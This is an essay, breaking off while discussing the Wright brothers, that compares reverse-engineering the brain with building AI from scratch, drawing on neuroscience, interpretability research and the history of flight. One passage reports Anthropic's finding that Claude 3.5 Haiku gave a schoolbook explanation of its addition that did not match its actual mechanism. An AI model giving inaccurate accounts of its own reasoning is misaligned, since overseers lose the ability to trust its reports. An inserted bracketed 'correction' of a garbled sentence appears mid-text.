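# Is it easier to reverse-engineer the human brain or to build intelligence from scratch?

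## What exactly is being compared?

People who want to build a machine with human-level intelligence can reverse-engineer the human brain or build from scratch. Reverse engineering means working out how an existing system does what it does, well enough to rebuild the function. Building from scratch means designing a system to reach a goal without first decoding a natural system that already reaches it. Forecasters of machine intelligence have long disagreed about which path is shorter, and their answers depend a good deal on what they take each strategy to include.

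The terms of this comparison can change meaning quickly, as they did in a 2010 exchange on LessWrong, a forum about human rationality whose members often discuss AI. In the post *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, Jacob Cannell proposed raising AIs in a simulated world where they would believe they were human, and assumed that a design loosely based on the brain would be a reasonably efficient way to make them. Cannell suggested in the comments that the brain's learning algorithm might already be close to the best possible. One critic asked how anyone could improve on the brain's efficiency without understanding exactly how it works, and added, "Reverse engineering a system is often harder than making one from scratch."

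One reply, apparently from Cannell because its writer defends "my assumptions", argued that the brain is in some sense a computer from the future. If engineers ten years ago had been given a current processor, they could not have built one at once, but having it would have greatly sped up their work. The next reply, probably from Tim Tyler, who took part in the discussion, objected that aeroplanes are not much like birds, hydraulics not much like muscles, loudspeakers not much like the human throat and microphones not much like the ear. Tyler's *Against Whole Brain Emulation* makes the same case with water filters and kidneys, the Hoover Dam and beaver dams, and submarines and fish.

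These remarks are compatible. The critic was comparing the total effort of two projects. The example of the time-travelling processor supports a weaker claim, that having a specimen to study shortens the work, whatever method the engineers use. The list of devices concerns history, and its writer later explained that engineered artefacts "are only rarely the result of reverse engineering biological entities". A specimen could help even if decoding it completely took more effort than it was worth, and engineers who learned from it might still build a machine that looked nothing like it.

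The term "reverse engineering" adds to the confusion, because engineers coined it for things that other engineers had made. Jorge Garcia, in a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, defined it as taking a human-made system and trying to analyse it. The archaeologist Gabriel Moshenska defined it as reasoning backwards from an artefact to the problem or specification behind it (quoted in Finn, 2016, *Comment on Gabriel Moshenska*). Nobody wrote a specification for the brain, so anyone who tries to reverse-engineer it has to decide what would count as having finished, and people have decided this in very different ways.

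### Four routes

The most literal route, usually called whole brain emulation, is to copy one person's brain by scanning it and running a detailed model of it on a computer. The result would be a counterpart of that person who already had their education. Copying requires knowledge of the brain's parts and how they connect, but its supporters, including the economist Robin Hanson, argue that it requires little understanding of how the whole is organised.

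In decoding, researchers would work out the procedures by which brains learn, remember and plan, then write those procedures into a machine whose parts need not resemble neurons. The machine would not contain any individual's memories. This is reverse engineering in the fullest sense, because the builders would understand why their machine works.

Borrowing requires much less. Engineers take an idea or two from neuroscience and combine them with mathematics and trial and error, without waiting for anyone to explain the brain. Inventing, at the far end, uses the brain at most as an existence proof, a working example that shows intelligence is possible but not how to build it.

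People disagree about how to classify AI that borrows ideas from the brain. A commenter on *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, a post about taking trained AI systems apart to see how they work, remarked that engineers often both reverse-engineer and build from scratch. Many ideas in deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks, have some inspiration in neuroscience, and the commenter called this "essentially reverse engineering the brain". By the definitions given above, it is building from scratch, because nobody decoded the brain first. The stricter usage seems better to me, since under the looser one a single hint from biology would make almost any AI system count as a success for reverse engineering, but both appear in the literature.

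[Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled: it should begin "The stricter usage is the more useful one, since on the looser one a single hint from biology would turn almost any AI system into a success for reverse engineering".]

People in this debate have misread each other over these differences. Another LessWrong user described Cannell as expecting strong AI to come from a circuit simulation of the human brain. Cannell denied this, replying that early strong AI would use many of the brain's principles but would not exactly simulate its circuits. In his essay, Tyler argues only against the forecast that copying the brain will succeed before any other approach. Tyler called that position extreme but did not object to searching the brain for clues.

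In a discussion of mind uploading, one commenter compared inventing general AI to learning to fly, and uploading a person to making one specific bird. The commenter argued that relatives would be unimpressed if a company promised to upload someone's mind, scanned the brain and then gave them a general AI. Someone replied that manufacturers and governments, who pay for research, would be very impressed. The aeroplane may therefore be good evidence about building general AI but nearly irrelevant to uploading a person.

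### What there is to find out

Even with the goal settled, "how the brain works" can mean several things. The neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information, which are what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. These are usually called the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels. *Marr's three levels for embryonic development* (2025) credits the scheme to Marr and Tomaso Poggio jointly.

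An adding chip illustrates the differences. Suppose an engineer finds an unlabelled chip that accepts two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and returns a third in the same range. At the computational level, the task is to discover which function the chip computes. Entering 3 and 5 gives 8, which suggests addition. But entering 200 and 100 gives 44, because the chip can't return 300 and subtracts 256 from the total. The function is addition modulo 256, which an engineer who tried only small numbers would have mistaken for ordinary addition.

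The algorithmic level describes how the chip reaches its answers. It might work through the binary digits from right to left, as in column addition by hand. If *a* and *b* are the digits in a column and *c* is the carry coming in, the chip writes 1 when an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 when at least two of them are. For 6 + 3, or 0110 + 0011, this gives 1001, which is 9. Another chip might store a table of all 65,536 possible pairs and look up each answer. The two chips give the same answer for every input, so their answers alone can't distinguish them. Timing might distinguish them, because the column method can take longer when a carry has to pass through many columns, as in 255 + 1.

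At the implementational level, a calculator is a set of transistors and wires. An engineer who traced all of them could build a working copy without learning that it adds numbers.

Copying a brain means working at this physical level, and decoding it means working at the algorithmic level. Inventors need only the computational level, a statement of the problem, and may solve it however they like. For the chip, inventing is by far the easiest approach, because "add, modulo 256" is a complete specification that any competent designer can meet. If nobody could state what a chip did, tracing its wires might be the only way to make a second one. Much of the argument about brains is over whether intelligence is more like the first chip or the second.

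Brains may not divide into levels as neatly as adding chips do. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and that Allen Newell and John Anderson both wanted to separate an algorithm from the cognitive architecture that runs it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) divides the physical level into a system's internal causal structure, its functions within a living organism, and its coupling to the environment. On that division, a perfect wiring diagram would cover only part of the physical level, which matters for copying a brain.

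Success at one level also doesn't guarantee success at the next. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a system of symbols and rules could correctly describe the problem people solve even if the mechanism in their heads is closer to an artificial neural network. Researchers could then have the right theory of what the mind computes and still be far from knowing how it does so.

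### Emulation and simulation

Copying a brain requires a standard for what counts as a copy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts the distinction between simulation and emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original system, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but may work differently inside. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

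Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine what the writer's brain is like. By contrast, a table of all the adding chip's answers is also a simulation, but a complete one, so it matches the chip on every question.

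Whether a model counts as an emulation depends on the level chosen. A model that reproduced the firing of every neuron but ignored the molecules inside would be an emulation at the level of neurons and a simulation of everything below it. Experts still disagree about whether neurons are enough, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who grade models on seven dimensions, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the capacity for connections to change. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons. A model that meets their minimum is a candidate emulation, and its fidelity is measured separately.

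A general AI that resembles no particular person is not an emulation or simulation of anyone, so it would be a mistake to count the lack of resemblance against it.

### Easier in what sense?

"Easier" can mean that a route takes less time, costs less money, requires less knowledge or is more likely to work. A route can be easier by one of these measures and harder by another. Copying the brain might require enormous sums for scanning and computing but comparatively little theory. Building intelligence from scratch might cost little once someone has a good theory of it, but that theory might be very hard to find.

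Dates are a poor guide to difficulty because they also depend on funding. Tyler argued that an emulation that does not yet work has no applications, and so is unlikely to attract funding. If so, copying could arrive late partly because it lacked money. Predictability is separate from both difficulty and arrival date. Tyler acknowledged that supporters of emulation favour it because the alternatives have less predictable timescales. Suppose, for illustration, that copying would certainly take 50 years, while inventing was equally likely to take 10 or 100. Copying would be quicker on average, at 50 years against 55, and a much safer plan, but inventing would still have an even chance of coming first.

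Forecasters cared which approach would succeed first because they expected its success to change the prospects of the other. Tyler thought that once engineers had built intelligent machines by other means, few people would bother with emulation, much as few now want aeroplanes with flapping wings. Some forecasters also hoped to learn about timing from older cases. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* outlined a project to compare evolution's and engineers' solutions to the same problems and draw inferences about AI.

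The order would also determine what sort of mind people had to deal with. Cannell expected AIs with humanlike minds to be friendly to humans, and Zanichelli and colleagues mention a similar hope that machines built on our own architecture might be easier to align with human values. Tyler drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that human minds become angry and aggressive too easily, and that nobody would buy a toilet-cleaning robot that wanted to emigrate to Australia and become a television star.

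## Why might working out an existing system be harder than inventing a new one?

In 1984 the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg published *Vehicles*, a book of thought experiments about imaginary robots. The first robots have little more than a sensor and a motor, and Braitenberg adds parts until readers are inclined to attribute aggression, foresight and even optimism to them. He called the lesson the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". According to *Braitenberg Vehicles* (1998), a page about a program that simulates the robots, the law means that guessing a machine's internal structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that behaves that way. If that holds for brains, it supports the LessWrong critic who called reverse engineering harder than starting from scratch.

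### Two sensors and two motors

Braitenberg's Vehicle 2 has a sensor and a motor on each side. Each sensor drives one motor, which speeds up as the sensor's reading rises. *From Bricks to Brains* (Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson, 2010) explains this design in its guide to building the vehicle out of Lego. Suppose the sensors respond to light, and a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 8 and the right one reads 5. If each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side, the left motor runs at 8 and the right at 5, so the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp, and slows down as the light fades. If the wires cross, the right motor runs at 8 and the left at 5, so the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp, speeds up as the light gets stronger, and hits the lamp.

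Braitenberg called the vehicle with uncrossed wires a coward and the other one aggressive. Neither vehicle has a part for recognising lamps, an estimate of distance, a memory of earlier lamps or a way of deciding whether to flee or attack, but an observer who saw only their movements might suppose that they did. To discover the mistake, the observer would have to think of a suitable experiment, such as putting the lamp exactly in front of the coward, where both sensors give the same reading and the vehicle drives straight into the lamp.

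Braitenberg gave a psychological explanation for the difficulty, which was that "when we analyze a mechanism, we tend to overestimate its complexity". He also argued that an inventor works by deduction, figuring out what known parts will do, whereas an analyst works by induction and has to search for a mechanism that fits. Dawson and colleagues illustrate the overestimate with a robot that drew a tangled line with a pen simply by following a moving light. The line was complicated because the light's path was, but somebody who had only the drawing might write a long program of turns and straight runs to reproduce it.

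Biologists may have made the same mistake. Female crickets find mates by following the males' song, and researchers typically proposed that they had separate mechanisms for locating and analysing the song. Dawson and colleagues describe a robot that Barbara Webb and colleagues built with a circuit of four artificial neurons, two for hearing and two for steering. Webb's team designed it only to locate sounds, but it also chose one song when several were playing, and it followed songs less well when the team changed the timing of the syllables. This selectivity came from the distance between its ears and the delays in its neurons. The robot shows that much of the evidence for separate song analysis was weaker than it looked, though it doesn't prove that crickets work the same way.

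The law is less helpful to would-be inventors of intelligence than it first appears, because Braitenberg's inventor can build something and see what it does, without aiming for a particular behaviour. One of Dawson's former students built two copies of Vehicle 2 and put a light on one, hoping the other would follow it in a convoy. It never did, even after she made brighter lights with their own battery packs. Other people watching the robots noticed complicated and interesting interactions, but she had wanted a convoy. Anyone trying to build human-level intelligence also has a particular result in mind, so they may find invention difficult too.

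### A box with five switches

A sealed box with five on/off switches and a lamp has 2^5 = 32 possible switch settings. A complete description of the box's behaviour is a table showing whether the lamp lights at each setting, and there are 2^32 = 4,294,967,296 possible tables.

If the box has no memory, finding the right table is easy. Each new setting the tester tries halves the number of possible tables. After 20 tests 4,096 remain, after 31 there are two, and the 32nd test leaves only the right one. Suppose the tests show that the lamp lights whenever at least three switches are on. As with the adding chip, the finished table can't show whether the box counts the switches or looks up the answer in a stored list.

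Going from the table to a circuit takes no ingenuity. For every setting that should light the lamp, an engineer adds a gate that responds only to that setting, then connects the gates so that any of them can switch the lamp on. The rule about three switches takes 16 of these gates, which is clumsy, but the same method works for all 4.3 billion tables.

The tester's job is much harder if the box has memory. Suppose the box follows the same rule until somebody enters a secret sequence of four settings, after which the lamp never lights again. The designer can specify the secret with 20 binary digits, five for each setting, but the tester faces 32^4, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. With a secret of six settings, there would be more than a billion. A tester who doesn't know how far back the memory reaches can never be sure the tests are complete. Finding the secret also ruins the box, so any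 further tests need another copy.

The box therefore supports Braitenberg, with two large qualifications. First, the engineer's job is easy because somebody has supplied the table, and nobody can write out a table for intelligence. Second, the tester struggles because the box is sealed and opening it might reveal the stored secret at once, whereas neuroscientists can open brains. It is unclear how much that helps them. *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, a set of notes for a robotics course, points out that it can be quite hard to explain how a mechanism produces its behaviour even with the wiring diagram.

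### Opening a radio and a games console

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagines his colleagues trying to repair an old transistor radio. They get funding for a large supply of identical working radios. They sort the parts by shape and colour, remove them one at a time, and shoot radios with metal particles to see which damage stops the music. A lucky researcher finds that the music depends on a wire leading to the aerial, and names the aerial the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds a different part that some radios need instead, and the two camps argue about which matters more.

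This work would let the biologists replace a part that had visibly burnt out, but it would not help if several adjustable parts were slightly out of tune, because a mistuned part looks the same and has the same connections. Lazebnik thought an engineer could fix the radio with near certainty because engineers share a precise, quantitative language for describing circuits, which lets them recognise an amplifier in a device they have never seen before. His own radio stayed broken, partly because its circuit diagram was lost. The story is satire, not evidence of what biologists would really do. Lazebnik was also hopeful about reverse engineering, since he wanted biologists to learn from engineers.

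Fifteen years later, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran something like Lazebnik's experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip's silicon and mapped the connections between its 3,510 switching transistors. A simulator built from that map reproduced the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, so Jonas and Kording had better data than any neuroscientist has ever had about a brain. They also knew that a good answer would describe how the chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves numbers between small internal stores called registers or sends them to a unit that does arithmetic.

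For behaviour, they used three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Neuroscientists often study what a brain region does by seeing what an animal loses when the region is damaged, so Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each permanently on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for just one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

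None of those 186 is a "Donkey Kong transistor", because no transistor on the chip is dedicated to a particular game. Transistors form simple circuits such as adders, and presumably one game happened to need a particular circuit while starting up and the others didn't. The test was also crude, because it would have counted a fault as harmless if it spoiled a game only after the first frame.

Their other analyses went much the same way:

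| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections, in the area around three registers | Several apparent types, including some that store data and some that invert signals | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups didn't explain how it computes |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that seemed strongly tuned to brightness | None of the five shown as examples was directly related to the pixel's brightness |
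| Looking for joint patterns among 64 transistors | Weak links between most pairs, but strong coordination overall | What the coordination was for |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that looked rather like those in brain recordings | The rhythms were side effects of the computation |
| Testing whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall |
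| Summarising the activity of all the transistors with six signals | Signals that tracked the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes information |

Several of these findings are true. The chip does have a clock, and someone who already understood computers would see why that mattered. But the methods didn't provide a way to get from such facts to the idea of a machine that carries out instructions. Jonas and Kording concluded that even unlimited data would not be enough to understand the brain with the approaches neuroscientists were using. They didn't measure how much work a successful analysis would take, so we can't tell from their study how much harder it would be than inventing the chip, which took a small team a few years.

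### Explanations that fit but are wrong

A method can also produce an answer that predicts a machine's behaviour well but describes the wrong mechanism. In *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, Marom, Meir, Braun and colleagues (2009) built a real version of Vehicle 2 with two ultrasonic "eyes" and connected it to a network of brain cells grown in a dish. When an eye detected an obstacle, it triggered a stimulus to the network. A program then used the order in which eight neurons first responded to identify which eye had sent the signal, and steered the robot away. The robot avoided obstacles for 25 minutes without any learning.

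The team then imagined a neurophysiologist who instead believed that the network encodes the obstacle's position in the total number of signals its neurons produce from moment to moment. To test this theory, they trained a statistical classifier on part of the recordings and tried it on the rest. It identified the correct eye about 90% of the time. The total therefore contained information about the obstacle's position, but the robot did not use it to steer. Most researchers would still take the classifier's accuracy as good support for the theory.

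Whether this counts as failure depends on the goal. Marom and colleagues wanted biology to find the real design principle, and by that standard this is a failure. But they accepted that practical reverse engineering succeeds when it finds a predictor that works, whatever happens inside the original. A robot built to steer by the total count would sometimes steer the wrong way, but it would be a recognisable copy of the function.

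The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons in crabs and lobsters, produces the rhythms that drive the stomach to grind and filter food. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of one of its circuits. They varied the strengths of the connections and the electrical properties of the cells, and found that very different combinations could produce almost indistinguishable rhythms. A biologist therefore can't work out which combination a particular lobster has by recording its rhythm, whereas someone who only wants to reproduce the rhythm can use any combination that works.

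### A circuit that nobody designed

Engineers divide machines into modules partly so that they can understand them. The brain evolved without that constraint, so it may be harder to understand than a processor. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex tested what happens when a process like evolution designs electronics. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes his experiment, which used a 100-cell corner of a chip whose cells can be rewired by software. The goal was a circuit that would give one steady output for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. This was difficult because the circuit had no clock and each cell responded in a few billionths of a second, while the tones repeated every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second.

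A computer generated 50 random configurations, each a string of 1,800 binary digits. It loaded each one onto the real chip, fed it the two tones and scored the output. For the next generation, it kept the best configuration and bred 49 others, mostly from high scorers, with small random changes. None of the original 50 could do the task at all. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit did it without visible errors. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

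Thompson then tried to find out which of the circuit's cells mattered. Tracing the connections ruled out about half, and fixing cells at constant values one after another showed that only 32 affected the result. (Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, a popular account, gives 37.) Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, so they would have looked irrelevant on a perfect diagram of the intended connections. Yet fixing one of them badly damaged the circuit's performance, even though that cell's output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells might be affecting their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

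Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later probed the circuit, simulated it and rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither the simulation nor the rebuilt version worked. They found that the circuit was completely inactive while each pulse of the tone was high, yet gave the right answer within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended. They could explain how the later stages produced a steady output, but not how the chip stored the length of the pulse. They could only guess that some charge was slowly building up or leaking away.

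This is an extreme case of Braitenberg's law, because the search produced the circuit without any understanding of how it would work. The circuit also depended on accidents of its temperature and its place on the chip. It worked perfectly only within a range of about 10°C, and its score fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, although another 100 generations of evolution repaired the damage. Brains have to work in varying conditions and in bodies that differ from one another, so they can't rely on accidents quite as delicate as these. Searching without understanding can also take a long time. Thompson could score a candidate in five seconds, but nobody can test a candidate for human-level intelligence that quickly.

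### How much better methods could help

The microprocessor study is an odd argument against reverse engineering, because somebody had already reverse-engineered the microprocessor before the neuroscience began. The resulting wiring diagram was good enough to run the games, so the project had fully succeeded at copying the chip. Jonas and Kording acknowledged that their study would have been impossible without the diagram.

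But the people who copied the chip knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, while neurons are far more complicated and partly random. They also couldn't photograph one layer of the chip, but because they knew how engineers normally design such circuits, they could infer 1,018 more transistors from the layout of the rest. A brain scan with a missing layer would be much harder to fill in.

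Jonas and Kording also made their task harder by using games. A game makes the chip do many things at once, so it is hard to tell what any one part contributes. They thought that damaging transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as adding two numbers. They didn't run such programs because biologists have no equivalent way of controlling an animal's brain. They also started without a theory of what the chip might contain. If they had known that processors have adders, they could have looked for one. They suggested methods that search for hierarchies of parts or compare several different processors, and proposed testing such methods on chips before trusting them on brains. However, they warned against generalising from processors to brains, because the two differ in many ways.

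The remark about adders suggests that analysis gets easier once somebody has invented something similar. The eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico believed that people could understand only what they had made, and Dawson and colleagues present building robots as a way to apply that idea. Webb's robot cricket, for example, gave biologists a simpler theory to test. If this is generally true, inventing machines that can learn and plan might be one of the better ways to find out how brains do it, and people who hoped to decode the brain first would have the order wrong.

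### Machines whose makers cannot fully explain them

Artificial neural networks are a harder case for Vico's principle that we understand what we make. Engineers choose a network's general structure, but training sets the strengths of its connections, known as weights, through many small adjustments that improve its performance. The engineers can read every weight, repeat any input exactly and change any part. Jonas and Kording noted in 2017 that researchers had made some progress in explaining networks that classify images, but that more complex ones remained opaque. They thought this was a bad sign for neuroscience, because the brain might be equally hard to understand if it learned in a similar way.

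In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the steps by which the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable substitute, trained to imitate them, and mapped how its components influenced one another on a given prompt. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they said that even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. These partial explanations are better than anything Jonas and Kording got from the processor, but Anthropic had built and released the model before its own researchers could explain most of what it did.

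They did manage to explain some of the model's abilities, including addition. When the model added 36 and 59, some of its components estimated the total while others computed that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. Someone who had only the model's answers and its explanation would have got the mechanism wrong.

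## What does the invention of the aeroplane show?

Engineers built a working flying machine before anyone could properly explain how a bird flaps its wings. People who expect AI to succeed without neuroscience therefore cite the aeroplane, and Tyler put it first in the list of devices that don't resemble their natural counterparts. People who want AI researchers to study the brain cite it too, because Wilbur and Orville Wright, the bicycle makers who made the first powered flights on 17 December 1903, spent a good deal of time watching birds. The best way to judge between these views is to find out where the aeroplane's parts came from.

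### Wings that don't flap

A bird's wings both hold it up and push it forward. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched a machine that separated these jobs. A fixed, slightly curved wing would hold it up, a separate mechanism would drive it forward, and a tail would steady it. Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, calls the separation of lift from thrust revolutionary for its time, and credits Cayley with turning inventors away from simply imitating birds.

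Cayley still studied birds and tried to calculate how much power a crow uses. But after 1799 an inventor could build a wing without reproducing a wingbeat. By the time the Wrights started work a century later, the Frenchman Alphonse Pénaud had flown a small model with Cayley's layout, powered by twisted rubber.

Another Frenchman, Clément Ader, built machines in the 1890s that looked more like flying animals than the Wrights' did, but flew much worse. They had wings shaped like a bat's and steam-driven propellers, so even Ader had given up flapping. Wright and Wright recalled in *The Early History of the Airplane* that the French government paid for one of the machines and that it was a failure.

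### One equation for every wing

The lift on a wing is

L = ½ × ρ × V² × S × C_L

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the density of the air, V is the wing's speed through the air, S is its area, and C_L is a number called the lift coefficient. In level flight the lift has to equal the weight.

The Wrights' 1903 Flyer is a good example. Orville's telegram home, which opens *The Achievement of Flight*, gives an average speed through the air of 31 miles per hour, or 13.9 metres per second. Kochersberger's *Reflections on the Wright Experience*, slides about a replica that flew in 2003, gives a wing area of 510 square feet (47.4 square metres) and a total weight of 750 pounds, a force of about 3,340 newtons. Air near sea level has a density of about 1.23 kilograms per cubic metre. Half the density times the speed squared is 0.5 × 1.23 × 13.9², or about 119 newtons per square metre, and multiplying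 by the wing area gives about 5,630 newtons. The wings therefore needed a lift coefficient of 3,340 ÷ 5,630, or about 0.6, the same value Culick assumes in his analysis of the Flyer.

This is what people mean when they say that flight has one simple principle. The equation has no term for feathers, hollow bones or flapping. It applies to a gliding stork and to a frame covered in cloth, and a designer can use it to trade one quantity for another. At half the speed, the Flyer's wings would have produced a quarter of the lift, so the brothers would have needed four times the wing area, or a better wing, to stay up.

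However, the equation is less informative than it looks, because it contains a lift coefficient. NASA's *Modern Lift Equation Interactive* describes this coefficient as "just a number" that covers all the complicated effects of the wing's shape, its angle to the wind and the stickiness of the air. In 1900, the only reliable way to find that number for each wing was to measure it.

The equation also leaves out control. A machine with the right amount of lift can still roll over or pitch into the ground, because the forces on it must also balance around three axes: nose up or down, one wing up or down, and nose left or right. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright (1901) showed this to engineers in Chicago with a sheet of paper. A sheet dropped level turns over and darts about "much after the style of an untrained horse", and he told them that people would have to learn to ride this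 kind of horse.

### What Lilienthal measured

The curve of the Flyer's wings came partly from birds, through the work of the German engineer Otto Lilienthal. Lilienthal studied birds' wings and measured the forces on a large number of curved surfaces. He published the results in 1889 in *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. He found that a curved surface produces more lift and less drag than a flat one.

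Other investigators doubted this, so the Wrights checked it with a glider and a spring scale. They flew the glider, then weighing 108 pounds, as a kite on a rope at an angle of 13° to the wind. If the air had pushed at right angles to the wing, as it does on a flat plate, the wing alone would have pulled backwards with a force of nearly 25 pounds. The scale showed 23 pounds, including the resistance of the frame and wires.

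Lilienthal's figures for the amount of lift seemed less trustworthy. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced scarcely a third of the lift they had calculated. Designers at the time used a lift equation that had a number called Smeaton's coefficient where the modern equation has half the air density. Published values for the coefficient ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005, according to NASA, and both Lilienthal and the Wrights had used the highest.

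The Wrights responded by building a wind tunnel and testing more than 200 shapes in it. They made full tables for nearly 50 of them, at angles from 0° to 45°. Culick explains that they had suspected Lilienthal's tables, but concluded that these were very good and that Smeaton's coefficient was wrong. The wind tunnel thus confirmed the findings of Lilienthal, who had studied birds, and the number it corrected had nothing to do with birds.

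The tables also helped with the propellers, which had no model in nature. The brothers had hoped to borrow a theory from marine engineers, but after a century of ships' propellers the engineers had only rules of thumb. The brothers decided to treat a propeller blade as a wing travelling in a spiral, and argued about the details for months, sometimes each adopting the other's position. By their own account, their first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had managed.

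### The buzzard and the cardboard box

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told a group of engineers that people already knew, to a certain extent, how to build adequate wings and engines. Nobody could balance and steer a flying machine, and he thought every other difficulty was minor. Lilienthal had steered his gliders by swinging his body. He made about 2,000 flights this way over five years, but the Wrights estimated that they added up to only five hours in the air. He died after a crash in 1896.

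The Wrights made their machine roll by twisting its wings, which they called wing warping. The wing tip that met the air at a steeper angle produced more lift than the other, and this tilted the machine. Of their ideas, this is the one most likely to have been copied directly from birds. In May 1900 Wilbur wrote to Octave Chanute, an engineer who had built gliders and written a history of attempts to fly. In the letter, which appears in Smithsonian's *The Wright Brothers*, he said he had watched buzzards recover from gusts by twisting their wing tips, which turned each bird into "an animated windmill".

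Orville later gave a different account. He said he could think of nothing original he and Wilbur had learned from birds, and that learning the secret of flight from a bird was "a good deal like learning the secret of magic from a magician". Once you know the trick, he said, you notice things you missed before. *The Critical Twist* (Callander, 1989) quotes this remark without giving a date or source.

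Wilbur's letter seems to contradict his brother, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Culick dates the kite on which Wilbur first tried wing warping to August 1899, nine months before the letter. Wilbur may have noticed the buzzards' trick because he had already thought of it, as Orville's comparison suggests. He may also have got the idea from a book, because he had read Étienne-Jules Marey's *Animal Mechanism* several times, and it describes how birds move their wings. Culick accepts that the idea came from watching birds. Anything the brothers or their acquaintances said later should be treated with care, because from 1909 the Wrights were suing other aircraft builders over the patent, and Chanute, by then on bad terms with them, was telling reporters and the opposing lawyers that the idea of twisting a wing was old.

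Even if a buzzard did supply the idea, it couldn't show anyone how to make a twisting wing out of wood, cloth and wire. According to Callander, Wilbur worked that out in the bicycle shop while idly twisting the cardboard box from an inner tube he had taken out for a customer. Bracing a pair of wings like a bridge, as Chanute had already done in a glider, made this practical.

Wing warping then caused a problem that watching birds had not led the brothers to expect. The wing with more lift also had more drag, so it fell behind, and the nose swung the wrong way. Wilbur discovered this in August 1901 because he was flying the glider himself. The brothers fixed it the following year with a movable rudder, but they didn't learn to turn reliably until 1905. Wilbur thought flying was the only way to learn. He said a person can sit on a fence and watch a horse, but most good riders learn by getting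 on. He also said that birds balance so skilfully that we can't see them doing it, and that we only appreciate the skill when we try to imitate it. That fits the suggestion that building something is a good way to find out what to look for in nature.

The sources of the Flyer's main parts were therefore quite mixed:

| Part | Where the Wrights got it | What birds contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wings with separate propulsion | Cayley's scheme | Gliding birds were a precedent for fixed wings, but the separate propulsion was a departure from birds |
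| Curved wing surface | Lilienthal's measurements and their own | The starting point |
| Bracing between the wings | Chanute's glider, which used a bridge design | Nothing |
| Twisting wings | Wilbur's cardboard box, for the mechanism | Possibly the idea |
| Movable surface in front, to raise or lower the nose | Their own attempt to avoid Lilienthal's fatal loss of control | Nothing |
| Propellers | Their own calculations | Nothing |
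| Petrol engine | Their own workshop | Nothing |

The Wrights didn't fully understand what they had built. According to Culick, none of the early inventors wrote down the equation for the forces that turn an aeroplane's nose up or down, so the Wrights couldn't work out whether their design was stable. It was unstable because its weight was too far back. Culick estimates that moving the balance point to the front of the wings would have required extra ballast equal to nearly 40% of the machine's weight. Abzug and Larrabee report in *Airplane Stability and Control* that the Flyer was almost unmanageable by anyone except the Wrights, who had trained themselves on a glider. Papachristodoulou and Culick found in *Flight Mechanics of the Wright Aircraft 1903-1912* (2003) that the brothers had no stable aeroplane until 1910, when they moved the horizontal control surface to the back. Cayley had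 put it there in 1799.

### Engines and muscles

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, has argued that engines mattered more than the measurement and piloting emphasised so far. In his January 2021 essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, he proposes that people built aeroplanes soon after engines could deliver as much power for their weight as a bird's muscles. On this view, the Wrights were first because of their insights, but the decade in which people first flew aeroplanes depended on progress in engines.

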